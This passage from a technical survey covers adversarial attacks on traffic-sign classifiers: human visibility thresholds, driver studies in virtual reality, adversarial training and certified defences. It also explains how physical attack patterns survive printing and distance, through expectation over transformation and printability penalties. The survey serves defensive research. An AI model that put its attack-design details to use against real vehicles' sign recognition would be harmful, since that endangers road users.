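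*Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a later paper on the same experiment, compares these thresholds with the common budget of 8 steps. The budget allows some changes that people notice, since they noticed the noise on the panda at half that strength. It also excludes some changes that people miss. The image network Inception V3 began to label the cat a lynx when the small rectangle reached 20 steps, but people typically noticed the rectangle only at 35. A defender who prepares only for changes of up to 8 steps would overlook the images between 20 and 35 steps, which fool the network and which people typically don't notice have been changed.

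The 2020 paper also put a number on the mismatch. If a measure matched human vision, every change that people just notice would have the same size by that measure. The researchers therefore divided the largest size at the threshold by the smallest:

κ = largest distance at the threshold ÷ smallest distance at the threshold

A perfect measure would have a κ of 1. For L-infinity, κ was about 14 on all three photographs, and for L2 it ranged from 90 to 143. A distance based on the internal values of Inception V3 did worse, at 355 to 854. For structural similarity, which TrISec relied on as evidence of invisibility, κ was above 11,000. Treating the participants who never noticed a change differently altered these numbers, but no measure got below 5.7 on any photograph. These are lower bounds, because the ten kinds of change tested don't cover every way an image can vary.

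The finding that all the measures fail is more reliable than their ranking. κ depends only on the two most extreme changes, and the experiment included changes to a single colour value, which about half the participants could not see even at 128 steps. Structural similarity averages over the whole picture, so changing one value barely affects it, and dividing by the resulting tiny distance makes κ very large. Structural similarity may do much better at comparing two patterns of faint noise, which is its main use in attack papers.

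The thresholds are probably lower than they would be in everyday viewing, because participants watched the change grow in place and could return to the original at any time. Someone who sees only the altered panda, once, would likely need a stronger change to notice anything.

### Detection rates at common budgets

Two more recent experiments asked people to judge images one at a time. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, proposed a way to make image networks more robust and surveyed 330 people to find out which attack budgets matter in practice. The images were 224-by-224-pixel photographs of birds. Each participant first saw a clean image next to one altered with a budget of 8/255, then a second pair with a budget of 1/255, as a warning that the task could be hard.

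The participants then judged 50 images made from ten photographs. Each photograph appeared once unaltered and once at each of four budgets, from 1/255 to 8/255. The participants almost always missed the faintest changes, but they caught most of the altered images at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka concluded that changes of 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as successful attacks, and that researchers should pay more attention to smaller budgets.

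Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found much lower detection rates. They developed M-Attack-V2, a targeted attack on vision-language models, and showed people 25 altered and 25 clean images in random order. On average across ten groups, participants flagged 27.4% of the altered images at a budget of 8 steps and 42% at 16. The researchers point out that 58% went unflagged at the larger budget, although the participants were looking for changes.

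The changes appear more visible when false alarms are taken into account than the detection rates alone suggest. At 16 steps, people wrongly flagged only 2% of the clean images, so they were very reluctant to call an image altered. Combining this with the detection rate gives a d′ of about 1.85. If the usual statistical assumptions hold, the same people would pick the altered image in a forced choice about 90% of the time. At 8 steps, with 6.9% false alarms, d′ is about 0.88 and the expected forced-choice score is about 73%, close to the usual threshold of 75%. This conversion is rough because it uses averages over many people and images, but it suggests that a budget of 8 was near the visibility threshold for this attack and 16 was well above it.

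In a second test, Zhao and colleagues compared four attacks at the same budget of 16 steps. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each attack. All the images were altered, but the researchers told participants that exactly half were and asked them to choose the 20 that looked most altered. Participants chose 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 32% from M-Attack-V2 and 30% from its predecessor, M-Attack.

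These four figures compare the attacks with each other and are not detection rates. Every participant had to choose half the images, so the average had to be 50%, and a low figure for one attack only means that another looked worse. But the ranking shows that attacks with the same L-infinity budget can differ greatly in how visible they are.

Without observers, researchers must rely on image measures. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) published a collection of altered images for testing programs that detect AI-generated pictures. They measured structural similarity and LPIPS, a distance calculated by a trained network. When the budget rose from 8 steps to 32, average structural similarity fell from 0.85 to 0.47 and LPIPS rose from 0.09 to 0.40. A low LPIPS or a structural similarity close to 1 shows that the measured distortion is small, but not that the change lies below a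 visibility threshold, so they explicitly declined to call any of their perturbations imperceptible. The same caution applies to TrISec's similarity of 0.999.

| Study | People | Task | Result by budget (steps out of 255) | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sen and colleagues | 42 | Increase the change until it is just visible, original available | Single-step attack on the panda noticed at 4 | Not applicable |
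| Redgrave and Czajka | 330 | Judge single images after seeing examples, 80% of them altered | 1: almost always missed; 4: most caught; 8: over 80% caught | Shown only in a chart |
| Zhao and colleagues | 10 groups | Judge single images, 50% of them altered | 8: 27.4% caught; 16: 42% caught | 6.9% and 2% |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | None | Image measures only | Structural similarity 0.85 at 8, 0.63 at 16, 0.47 at 32 | Not applicable |

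At a budget of 8, people caught over 80% of the altered images in one study and 27.4% in another. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. Redgrave and Czajka showed participants examples of the noise beforehand, and each bird appeared five times, so people could compare versions from memory. Four out of five images were altered, which may have made people more willing to flag one. Many bird photographs also have a smooth, out-of-focus background, where noise is easier to see. The noise also came from different attacks, and Zhao and colleagues' second test suggests that this alone can make a large difference. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time on the same images, so how much each contributed is unknown.

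All of these studies used general photographs, not traffic signs, so their figures cannot serve as thresholds for signs. Noise would probably be more visible on a sign's plain colours than on feathers. Small sign images also have coarse pixels, so a change of a few steps appears as a pattern of squares when someone enlarges the image. On the road, distance, glare and the short viewing time make changes harder to see. A change of up to 8/255 on a stop sign may therefore be plainly visible to an engineer reviewing the recording but invisible to a driver.

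### Drivers and altered stop signs in virtual reality

For the main experiment in Avara, Ma and colleagues gave licensed drivers virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes. The simulated car drove itself at 30 miles per hour through a suburb without other traffic, and participants could take over with a hand controller. The route had three intersections. The first had a normal stop sign, the second a dirty one and the third an altered one. The car stopped at the first two and drove straight past the third, because the researchers had programmed it to behave as if the attack had worked.

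The paper's introduction reports 60 participants, but its description of the method reports 89. The participants were 18 to 45 years old, and the researchers recruited them through university mailing lists. Of the 89, 25 had some experience with autonomous vehicles. The advertisements described a study of the usability of an autonomous car, so the participants did not arrive expecting tampered signs.

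The altered signs came from five attacks: the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues, a shadow cast on the sign at three strengths, SLAP, FTE, and the fast gradient sign method at budgets of 0.0175 and 0.02. SLAP and FTE produced conspicuous patterns. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the two budgets correspond to about 4.5 and 5 steps out of 255. The paper's text mentions seven settings, but its charts show eight.

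Ma and colleagues measured awareness in three ways:

- After the drive, participants rated how abnormal each sign had looked, from 1 ("normal as usual") to 5 ("very abnormal").
- The eye tracker recorded how long their gaze rested on one spot on average.
- The software recorded whether they took control before reaching the sign.

The altered signs stood out more than the dirty sign on all three measures. The average rating was 3.60 for the altered signs and 2.28 for the dirty sign. The gaze measure was 0.37 for the altered signs and 0.16 for the dirty sign, and the takeover measure was 0.69 and 0.16. The researchers rescaled their measures for this comparison, so 0.69 does not mean that 69% of the drivers took over. Before learning anything about attacks, 37 participants (42%) took control at the altered sign.

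It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the look of the sign. The altered sign always came third, and it was the only one at which the car failed to brake. Ma and colleagues moved it to the end because, in a pilot where it came second, the car's failure to stop surprised people and made them more cautious at the next intersection. One participant took over at every intersection out of general distrust.

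At the simulator's default braking rate, the car needs only about 9 metres to stop from 30 miles per hour. A driver who waited to see whether it would brake would have had about 0.7 seconds to take over before the sign, so many of those who acted in time had probably decided to before they could tell that it wasn't braking. They may have been reacting to the sign itself, or to a car that approached intersections too fast for comfort.

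The drivers' responses also varied with the attack. Drivers looked at the SLAP signs for a long time and rated them highly abnormal, but only 52% took over, the lowest rate the paper reports for any single attack. The rate was 58% for FTE, 70% for the fast gradient sign method and 81% for the shadow attack. These rates are hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 42%, so they are best treated as a rough ordering. Even so, the signs that looked strangest were not the ones that most often made drivers take over. A shadow on a stop sign may have alarmed drivers because it looked like damage, and one reported seeing a black hole in the sign.

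The fast gradient sign method result is the most relevant to near-invisible attacks, and it does not support calling the method invisible. People rated the sign with the larger budget as more abnormal than the sign with the smaller one, looked at it longer and took over more often. The budgets are close to the 4 steps at which people noticed this kind of noise on the panda. But Ma and colleagues had adjusted the light and the speed to make the signs easier to see, and they did not test changes small enough for drivers to miss, so they did not measure a threshold.

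### Image measures and what drivers notice

Ma and colleagues then checked whether four common image measures could predict the drivers' responses. The measures were L2; L1, the sum of all the individual changes; a version of structural similarity; and perturbation sensitivity distance, which is meant to account for how visible a change is in its surroundings. They calculated correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation.

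No measure predicted all three kinds of response. L1 had a correlation of 0.43 with takeovers but −0.11 with gaze, while L2 had a correlation of −0.18 with takeovers and 0.36 with gaze. Perturbation sensitivity distance, the measure designed for visibility, had a correlation of −0.02 with takeovers. The researchers concluded that the common measures do not capture what drivers perceive, and suggested using human responses when training networks to resist attacks.

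They nevertheless considered L2 the more relevant measure, because it correlated with both gaze and the abnormality ratings. But the correlation with the ratings was −0.39, so signs with a larger L2 change tended to be rated less abnormal, whereas a useful measure of visibility should rise with the ratings. The experiment had only eight altered signs, so one unusual sign could shift any of these correlations considerably. The data support a preference for L2 less well than they support the general conclusion, which agrees with Sen and colleagues' results on photographs.

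### Noticing, suspecting and expecting a failure

Inconspicuous attacks rely on people explaining away the changes they notice. A driver can see a change without finding it suspicious, or find it suspicious without expecting the car to fail. One participant in Avara noticed the faintest of the three shadows and thought it was normal. Another saw a black hole, guessed that the sign was broken, and switched to manual driving. Neither participant mentioned an attack, although switching to manual was the right response.

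For *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks* (2023), Zhang, Chen and Xiong surveyed 100 car owners in the United States, only eight of whom had experience with autonomous driving. The participants saw pictures of a normal stop sign and one with a visible adversarial pattern, and of a clean road and one with a patch of simulated dirt that can make a car leave its lane. They rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that each picture showed a stop sign or clear lane lines, and that a car's AI would recognise them. The researchers did not tell them that anyone had tampered with the images.

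People could tell the altered pictures from the normal ones and rated the altered ones clearly lower. They also trusted the AI less than themselves, especially with the altered stop sign. But their average rating of the AI on altered images was still above 4, the middle of the scale, so they leaned towards thinking it would cope. Zhang and colleagues took this to mean that people were unaware of the attacks. The stop sign ratings allow a milder reading, that people underestimated the problem more than they overlooked it, because they expected the AI to have more trouble with the altered sign than they would.

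The same researchers cite an earlier study in which people were more confident than expected that AI systems would recognise an altered stop sign. This overconfidence is understandable, because a person can easily read a stop sign with a pattern on it and has little reason to think that a computer would read it as something else.

Each participant then watched one of two simulated drives, both about 11 seconds long. In one, the car failed to recognise the altered stop sign and overshot it. In the other, the dirty patch caused the car to steer into an oncoming truck. After either video, people wanted to take over and believed that a human would have done better, but they did not think that an attack had caused the problem. They were more inclined to suspect an attack in the stop sign video than in the dirty road video. Other reactions to the two videos are hard to compare because only one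 ended in a collision. Participants said that warnings and explanations of what the AI was doing would help them take over safely.

Drivers who notice that the car is doing something wrong can prevent the consequences of an attack without recognising it as one. In Avara, 64% of the participants correctly reported that the car had behaved abnormally at the third intersection, but only 42% had taken control there. Ma and colleagues then explained adversarial attacks to the participants, showed them examples that did not appear in the experiment, and had them drive again. This time 84% identified the right intersection and 64% took over.

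Some of that improvement probably came from practice, since the participants had already seen the car run the third stop sign. No comparison group drove twice without the explanation. About a third still did not take over on the second drive, mostly those who faced convincing signs such as the one with the faintest shadow.

In both driver studies, the cars simply ignored a stop sign. A targeted misclassification could also make the car display a false speed limit or act on it. A driver who has just seen a stop sign might find "speed limit 80" on the dashboard suspicious, or might never look at the dashboard. Neither study tested which is more likely.

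## Training and mathematical guarantees against small changes

People often miss a change of one or two steps in each pixel value, so a network has to withstand such changes without human help. Engineers can train it on attacked images, which often works but doesn't guarantee protection against attacks they did not try. They can also have it classify many noisy copies of an image, take the most common answer, and calculate how large a change to the image must be before it could alter that answer.

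### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower the loss on the training images, while adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst altered version of each image:

minimise over θ the average of max L(x + δ, y; θ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The training program approximates the worst δ with an attack, usually projected gradient descent. Training then runs as a loop:

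1. The program takes a small batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. It attacks the network in its current state, looking for a perturbation within ε that raises the loss for each image's correct class.
3. It adjusts the weights so that the network is more likely to classify the altered images correctly.
4. It moves to the next batch and attacks again from scratch, because perturbations calculated for the old weights may no longer work.

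Step 2 takes most of the computation. With seven rounds of attack per image, each training step takes about eight times as much computation as usual. In *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) reduced this by attacking only 20% to 30% of the images in each batch. They chose the images for which the network's output changed most after a harmless edit, and matched or exceeded the robustness of other training methods on four general image datasets. Their edits include mirroring, which would have to be left out for traffic signs because it turns "keep left" into "keep right".

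In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) trained versions of a small network on LISA signs with budgets of 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. The table gives the share of signs that each version classified correctly under a 20-round white-box attack.

| Largest budget in training | No attack | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
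| None | 98.69% | 89.54% | 61.58% | 24.65% | 5.14% |
| 4 | 99.13% | 96.95% | 91.90% | 56.53% | 12.02% |
| 8 | 98.72% | 96.68% | 93.64% | 76.22% | 28.13% |
| 16 | 96.95% | 95.03% | 92.51% | 86.76% | 54.01% |
| 32 | 65.63% | 53.83% | 50.78% | 46.08% | 36.49% |

Training with perturbation budgets up to 16 raised accuracy against an 8-step attack from about 25% to 87%, while accuracy on clean signs fell by less than two points. Training with budgets up to 32 ruined the network even for clean signs. These results count any wrong class as an error, not just the class an attacker has chosen.

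Adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy much more on harder tasks. When Redgrave and Czajka applied the standard method to a network that identifies 200 bird species, its accuracy on clean photographs dropped from 74% to 35%. Their own method, which leaves the most informative parts of each training image unaltered, kept clean accuracy at 57% but resisted 8-step attacks less well than the standard method. Sign classifiers probably lose less accuracy because signs have few classes and bold designs.

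More recent sign experiments often measure something other than resistance to small image changes. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports 98.87% accuracy on GTSRB with adversarial training, but the attacker in that experiment had tampered with the training images, so the figure does not show how well the network would read an altered sign.

### Testing a defence with an attack made for it

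Testing with a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025), the single-step method did far less damage to undefended GTSRB networks than projected gradient descent with the same budget. Projected gradient descent cut the accuracy of one of these networks, AlexNet, by 47%. The number of rounds also affects the result. Wu and colleagues' undefended network classified 34% of signs correctly after a 7-round attack at 8 steps, but 25% after 20 rounds.

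A defence can also disable the usual attacks without making the network more robust. Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016, trains a second network on softened class scores from the first. In use, the second network's raw values (logits) lie so far apart that the winning class scores almost exactly 1. The gradient of the loss then nearly vanishes, so attacks that follow it stall. Carlini and Wagner broke the defence with an attack that uses the logits, whose gradient is still informative. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, one of the few early studies of defences for traffic sign recognition tested distillation and adversarial training on GTSRB against only two older attacks.

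Redgrave and Czajka therefore used AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that includes the gradient-free Square Attack. Such a package is a sensible minimum, but it cannot be tailored to every defence. For example, an attacker who knows that a network classifies an image by a vote over noisy copies would average the gradient over many of these copies.

Adversarial training protects some images less well than others. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) describes a network trained this way on German signs with a budget of 8 steps. Attacks within that budget succeeded much more often on the test images that differed most from the training images. An average over a test set can hide this, and an attacker may be able to exploit it by choosing an unusual-looking sign.

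MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, trained sign classifiers to match written descriptions of each sign. On GTSRB, this raised one network's accuracy under artificial shadows from 61% to 74%. But they calculated the attacks on other, fixed networks and then transferred them to the defended one. They left attacks with direct access to the defended network for future work, so it is unknown whether the gain would hold against them.

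### Randomised smoothing

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the network's answer for a given image. It covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived one from a simple vote:

1. The program makes many copies of the image and adds fresh random noise to every pixel value of each copy.
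2. The network classifies each copy.
3. The class with the most votes becomes the answer.

The network and the vote together form the smoothed classifier. For the noise, the program draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every perturbation with an L2 size below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

- **R** is the certified radius, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.
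- **σ** is the standard deviation of the noise, on the same scale.
- **p_A** is the probability that the network gives the winning class, A, for a noisy copy.
- **p_B** is the same probability for the runner-up, B.
- **Φ⁻¹** is the function z from the formula for d′, which converts a probability into a position on the bell curve.

The guarantee holds because the noisy copies of x and of x + δ have the same distribution, except that the second is shifted by δ. If the shift is small compared with σ, the two distributions overlap so much that the network must assign each class a similar share of the copies in both. In the worst case, a shift of size ‖δ‖₂ lowers the z-score of class A's probability by ‖δ‖₂/σ and raises class B's by the same amount. R is the size of the shift at which the two probabilities would become equal.

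Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network classifies 99% of the noisy copies of a stop sign as "stop" and 1% as "speed limit 80". The bell-curve positions are +2.33 and −2.33, so

R = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 0.58

The program can't know p_A and p_B exactly, so it estimates them from a sample. As *Robust and Accurate* (2022) explains, the program first uses a few copies to pick the likely winner, then counts that class's votes among a larger number of new copies and uses the count to calculate a conservative lower bound for p_A. If the bound is above one half, the program uses it as p_A and takes the worst case, in which all remaining votes go to B. The formula then shortens to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise, the program gives no certificate.

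The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies are classified as "stop", the lower bound on p_A at 99.9% confidence is only about 0.9993, which gives a radius of about 0.80 when σ is 0.25. The bound also has a chance of up to 0.1% of being wrong.

Classifying each sign thousands of times takes too long for many uses. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) proposes a faster way to certify. It also shows why the underlying network has to learn from noisy images. Certified accuracy drops sharply if the network is trained only on clean images, since the noise is large. A standard deviation (σ) of 0.25 is 64 steps on the 255-step pixel scale.

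MohajerAnsari and colleagues found similar problems on signs in 2026 when they added noise voting to networks trained without noise. Under artificial shadows and light, accuracy fell in 11 of 16 combinations of network, dataset and attack. One LISA network lost 72 points of accuracy even on clean signs. These results are evidence against using noise voting without training on noise, but they do not contradict the guarantee.

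### How the radius compares with what people notice

On the scale from 0 to 255, a radius of 0.58 is an L2 size of about 148. Spread evenly over all pixel values, that comes to

148 / √3,072 ≈ 2.7 steps per value for a 32-by-32 colour image

148 / √150,528 ≈ 0.4 steps per value for a 224-by-224 colour image

The second figure is smaller because the larger image spreads the same total over 49 times as many values. Rounding would erase a change of 0.4 steps, but an attacker could instead change about 15% of the values by one full step and stay within the radius.

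Both figures are small compared with the measured visibility thresholds. Redgrave and Czajka's participants almost always missed changes of a full step per value in 224-by-224 photographs. Sen and colleagues' participants typically noticed the changes projected gradient descent made to the macaw image only at an L2 size about seven times the certified radius. Many changes that people can't see are therefore outside the certified radius, and some of them may fool the network.

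For the small image, 2.7 steps looks closer to the thresholds, but researchers measured the thresholds on larger photographs. The guarantee also covers some visible changes, such as changing each of a single pixel's three colour values by 86 steps.

More noise would widen the radius. Certifying 4 steps per value on a 224-by-224 image with the same 99% of votes would require a σ of about 2.6, more than two and a half times the full range from black to white, and no network could be expected to read a sign through that much noise. Cohen and colleagues found the same trade-off at ordinary noise levels, where a larger σ certified larger radii but lowered accuracy at small ones. On LISA, Wu and colleagues' smoothed network classified 98% of clean signs correctly with a σ of 0.25 and 88% with a σ of 1.

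### Certified accuracy on signs

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. *CARE* (2022) compares several methods on 12 GTSRB classes at 32 by 32 pixels. The plain method trains a network on noisy images and takes the majority vote of its predictions on noisy copies of each test image. CARE adds 20 networks that recognise features such as an octagonal border, and combines their predictions through rules such as "an octagon is a stop sign".

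| Certified radius | Same size spread evenly (steps) | Plain smoothing | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 97.9% | 99.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 92.6% | 96.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 78.6% | 79.4% |
| 1.0 | 4.6 | 53.3% | 57.8% |
| 1.2 | 5.5 | 47.7% | 51.9% |

At the radius in the worked example, between a fifth and a quarter of the signs have no certificate with either method. The figures also somewhat overstate performance, because each entry is the best of three noise levels and no single network achieves all the figures in the column. The 12 classes include only three speed limits, 20, 50 and 120. Accuracy would probably be lower on all 43 classes, where a network also has to tell 30 from 80.

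A classifier's accuracy under the worst attack of a given size is at least its certified accuracy and at most its accuracy under any particular attack of that size. With a σ of 0.5, Wu and colleagues' smoothed network classified 91% of LISA signs correctly under an attack with an L2 size of 0.5. The two datasets differ too much to subtract one figure from the other, but a gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is normal. Part of the gap arises because the proof is conservative, and part may be due to attacks that nobody has found.

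### Stickers, light and ordinary errors

A typical sticker changes an image far more than an L2 certificate covers. Wu and colleagues simulated the stickers by Eykholt and colleagues on 40 images of stop signs. Under the strongest version of the attack, the undefended network classified 25% of them correctly, the best adversarially trained network 42.5%, and the best smoothed network 62.5%. When they instead trained a network on images with an adversarial rectangle, which resembles a sticker more closely, accuracy under the sticker attack rose to 90.5%, though accuracy on clean signs fell from 98.7% to 92.5%.

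Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) found the same on general photographs in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. A network trained against L-infinity changes classified only 0.5% of images correctly when the attacker could choose among five kinds of change, including shifted colours and slight distortions of shape. Training against LPIPS, the network-based distance, raised this to 32.5%. This training comes closer to defending against any change people fail to see, but a stronger attack based on the same distance cut the most robust network's accuracy to 2.4%.

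Defenses against stickers can also be certified. PatchCleanser covers parts of the image with black masks, arranged so that at least one mask hides a patch up to a given size, wherever it is. It classifies the image under each mask and, where the answers disagree, under pairs of masks. The certificate holds if the network classifies the clean sign correctly under every pair. PatchCleanser can then reject a wrong answer given under one mask, because adding the mask that hides the patch restores the correct answer.

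In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) could certify only 1.7% to 4.8% of GTSRB images with normally trained networks. They could certify none of the 651 speed limit signs, because a mask over the centre hides the digits. Training the networks on masked images raised the certified share of GTSRB images to between 53.5% and 60.0%. The better network, ResNet-50, also classified 85.7% of images correctly under an actual patch attack. That attack targeted the undefended network, so an attack on the whole defence could lower this figure, though not below 60.0% for patches of this size.

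The certificate covers one square patch containing 2.4% of the image's pixels, or about 12 by 12 cm on a stop sign that fills the image. It does not cover several separate stickers, like those of Eykholt and colleagues, or a faint change across the whole sign.

Changes in lighting easily exceed the L2 radius too. Dimming an image by 10% moves a mid-range value of 128 by about 13 steps, nearly five times the 2.7 steps in the worked example. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), standard classifiers reached about 50% accuracy on the ten largest GTSRB classes when the test images differed in brightness from the training images. Networks trained with realistic simulated brightness changes scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher.

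The certificates for GTSRB also leave out the detector. In a car, a small change to the camera image could make the detector miss the sign or draw its box one pixel further left. Even a one-pixel shift can greatly change the classifier's input. If the shift changes 60 pixels along the edges of letters by 200 steps in each of two colours, the change has an L2 size of about 2,200, or 15 times the certified radius.

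A certificate guarantees a stable answer, but that answer can be wrong. If a network reads a blurred 80 as a 30 in nearly all noisy copies, the wrong answer gets a large certified radius. Certified accuracy doesn't count such signs as correct, but a car on the road has no label to check its answer against. Signs can be hard to recognize even without an attacker. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists motion blur, bad weather, low resolution, glare, rare signs and regional differences in design as persistent problems.

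## Printed signs and how much of a faint change reaches the camera

An attacker who cannot access a car's camera data can print a perturbation and attach it to the sign. The camera photographs the print, and software processes the photograph before a network classifies it. Printing, photographing and processing all alter the pattern, and most of these steps weaken fine, faint detail more than large shapes.

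### Ink, paper and glare

A printer mixes a few inks and cannot reproduce every colour that a calculated pattern may contain. Eykholt and colleagues therefore gave their attack a penalty for colours outside the printer's range:

NPS = Σ Π |p̂ − p|

The product runs over all printable colours p, and the sum runs over the colours p̂ in the pattern. A printable colour adds nothing to the sum because one of its distances is zero. A colour far from anything the printer can produce adds a lot, so training the attack steers the pattern away from it.

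Paper also reflects much less light than a real sign. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, drove towards printed stop signs with a camera on the windshield. Their detector found the prints later than real signs, whether or not the prints were perturbed. The researchers attributed the delay to the prints being smaller, blurrier and less reflective.

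Glare reduces contrast. Suppose two neighbouring patches differ by 8 steps, and sunlight bouncing off the surface adds equal light to both. If the extra light doubles the total and the camera halves its exposure to compensate, the difference shrinks to 4 steps.

### A 75 cm sign at 50 metres and at 10

The loss from distance is easy to calculate. Suppose a sign is 0.75 m wide and the camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, which is a measure of its magnification. The width of the sign in the image is

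width in pixels = 2,000 × 0.75 / distance in metres

Suppose also that the attacker prints a pattern of 5 mm squares, each randomly 8 steps lighter or darker than the sign's colour. A pixel records the average of all the squares it covers, so the lighter and darker ones partly cancel.

| Distance | Width of the sign | Sign surface per pixel | Squares per pixel | Typical change that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
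| 10 m | 150 pixels | 5 mm wide | 1 | 8 steps |
| 25 m | 60 pixels | 12.5 mm wide | about 6 | 3.2 steps |
| 50 m | 30 pixels | 25 mm wide | 25 | 1.6 steps |

The first row is a best case, since it assumes the squares line up exactly with the pixels. A regular checkerboard of the same squares would almost vanish at 50 metres. Squares 10 cm wide would span four pixels at that distance and keep most of their strength, but a person could also see them from much further away.

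The far distances matter because a car has to recognise a stop sign early enough to brake for it. At 50 km/h, a car that takes one second to react and then brakes gently, at 3 m/s², needs about 46 metres to stop. If it first recognised the sign at 10 metres, it would have to brake immediately at nearly 10 m/s², which is about the limit of ordinary tyres on dry asphalt.

Motion blur is strongest close to the sign. Suppose the sign stands 3 metres to the side of the camera's path and the exposure lasts 10 milliseconds, as it might at dusk, during which the car moves 14 cm. At 10 metres, this smears the sign across about 8 pixels, or 4 cm of its surface, but at 50 metres the smear is only a third of a pixel. In dim light, a fine pattern can therefore fail both far from the sign and close to it. In bright sunshine, exposures are much shorter and blur matters less.

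### Inside the camera's software

Sensor noise weakens an attack less than its size would suggest. It may change each pixel value by more than the perturbation does, but random changes largely cancel out, as in the linear example. Noise reduction is a bigger obstacle because it smooths out the small differences between neighbouring pixels that largely make up a faint perturbation.

The camera also adjusts exposure, colour balance and contrast to suit the whole scene, so the same ink can produce different pixel values from one frame to the next. Compressing the video removes more detail. Common formats such as JPEG divide a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and store fine detail less precisely than broad shapes. They usually store colour at a lower resolution than brightness, so fine coloured dots lose more detail than fine grey ones. The phones and action cameras in most of the experiments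 below compress their video. A car's sign reader may receive uncompressed images, which would keep more of the pattern.

Finally, the software resizes the sign to fit the classifier. If the classifier takes images of 32 by 32 pixels, each input pixel covers 2.3 cm of the sign, even when the car is close. The 5 mm squares that survived at 10 metres now average out to less than 2 steps. No experiment described here measured all these losses separately, so their relative importance in a real car is unknown.

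### Printed patterns at two distances

Lu and colleagues measured the combined effect of distance. They altered 100 photographs of stop signs so that the detector YOLO would miss the sign, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were small, these distances correspond to roughly 2 and 5 metres from a full-size sign.

Two of the three attacks had a limit of 51 steps, far above the visibility thresholds for this kind of noise. Lu and colleagues chose such large changes to give the attacks a good chance of working, and mention that smaller changes did even worse when printed.

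They reported a "destruction rate", the share of altered signs that no longer fooled the detector after being printed and photographed. For an attack that takes many small gradient steps, the rate rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres. They also used the fast gradient sign method to calculate a coarser pattern against a sign classifier. This pattern became more effective with distance, and its destruction rate fell from 70% to 22%.

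Both results are in the direction expected from the calculation above, but the numbers of signs were small. At 1.5 metres, YOLO found 28% of the clean prints in the first comparison and 30% of 30 prints in the second. Because it missed most of the clean signs, the effect of an attack is hard to measure.

In the driving test, YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. It labelled one sign a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others, and Lu and colleagues thought low resolution was a more likely cause of the error than the perturbation. They concluded that a majority vote over the frames would protect a car. But they had calculated each perturbation for a single fixed image and had not designed it to work at other distances and angles.

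### Expectation over transformation

To make a printed pattern work from many viewpoints, researchers optimise it over many simulated views at once. This method, expectation over transformation, comes from Anish Athalye and colleagues. It replaces the loss for one image with an average:

minimise over δ: average over T of L(T(x + δ), y*) + λ‖δ‖

T is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change in size or brightness. In each round, the attacker's program applies a batch of these to the altered sign, computes the gradient for each version, and averages the gradients before adjusting δ. The last term penalises large changes, and λ sets how strongly. A mask confines δ to the sign's surface.

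The averaging favours coarse patterns. In one view, a small dot may land on a pixel where extra brightness favours the attacker's class, and in the next, on a pixel where it favours the correct class. These effects cancel over many views, so the program gains little from small dots. A patch 10 cm wide covers much the same part of the sign in every view, so its effects add up.

The averaging also favours strong patterns. If only half of a pattern's effect survives in a typical view, the change must be twice as large to have the same effect on a linear classifier. Very small perturbations can disappear in printing and filming, so *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) uses the penalty max(‖δ‖, L), which stops falling once the change δ is smaller than L.

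*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) describes two altered cat pictures from OpenAI. The first fooled a classifier at several sizes, with a slight blurring of the fur that most people would probably miss. The second also worked at several orientations, but its flaws were obvious. Expectation over transformation thus makes printed attacks more reliable but also more visible. A faint printed attack may still be possible, since the necessary size of the change depends on the network and on the range of views.

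### The sticker attack and the dispute over detectors

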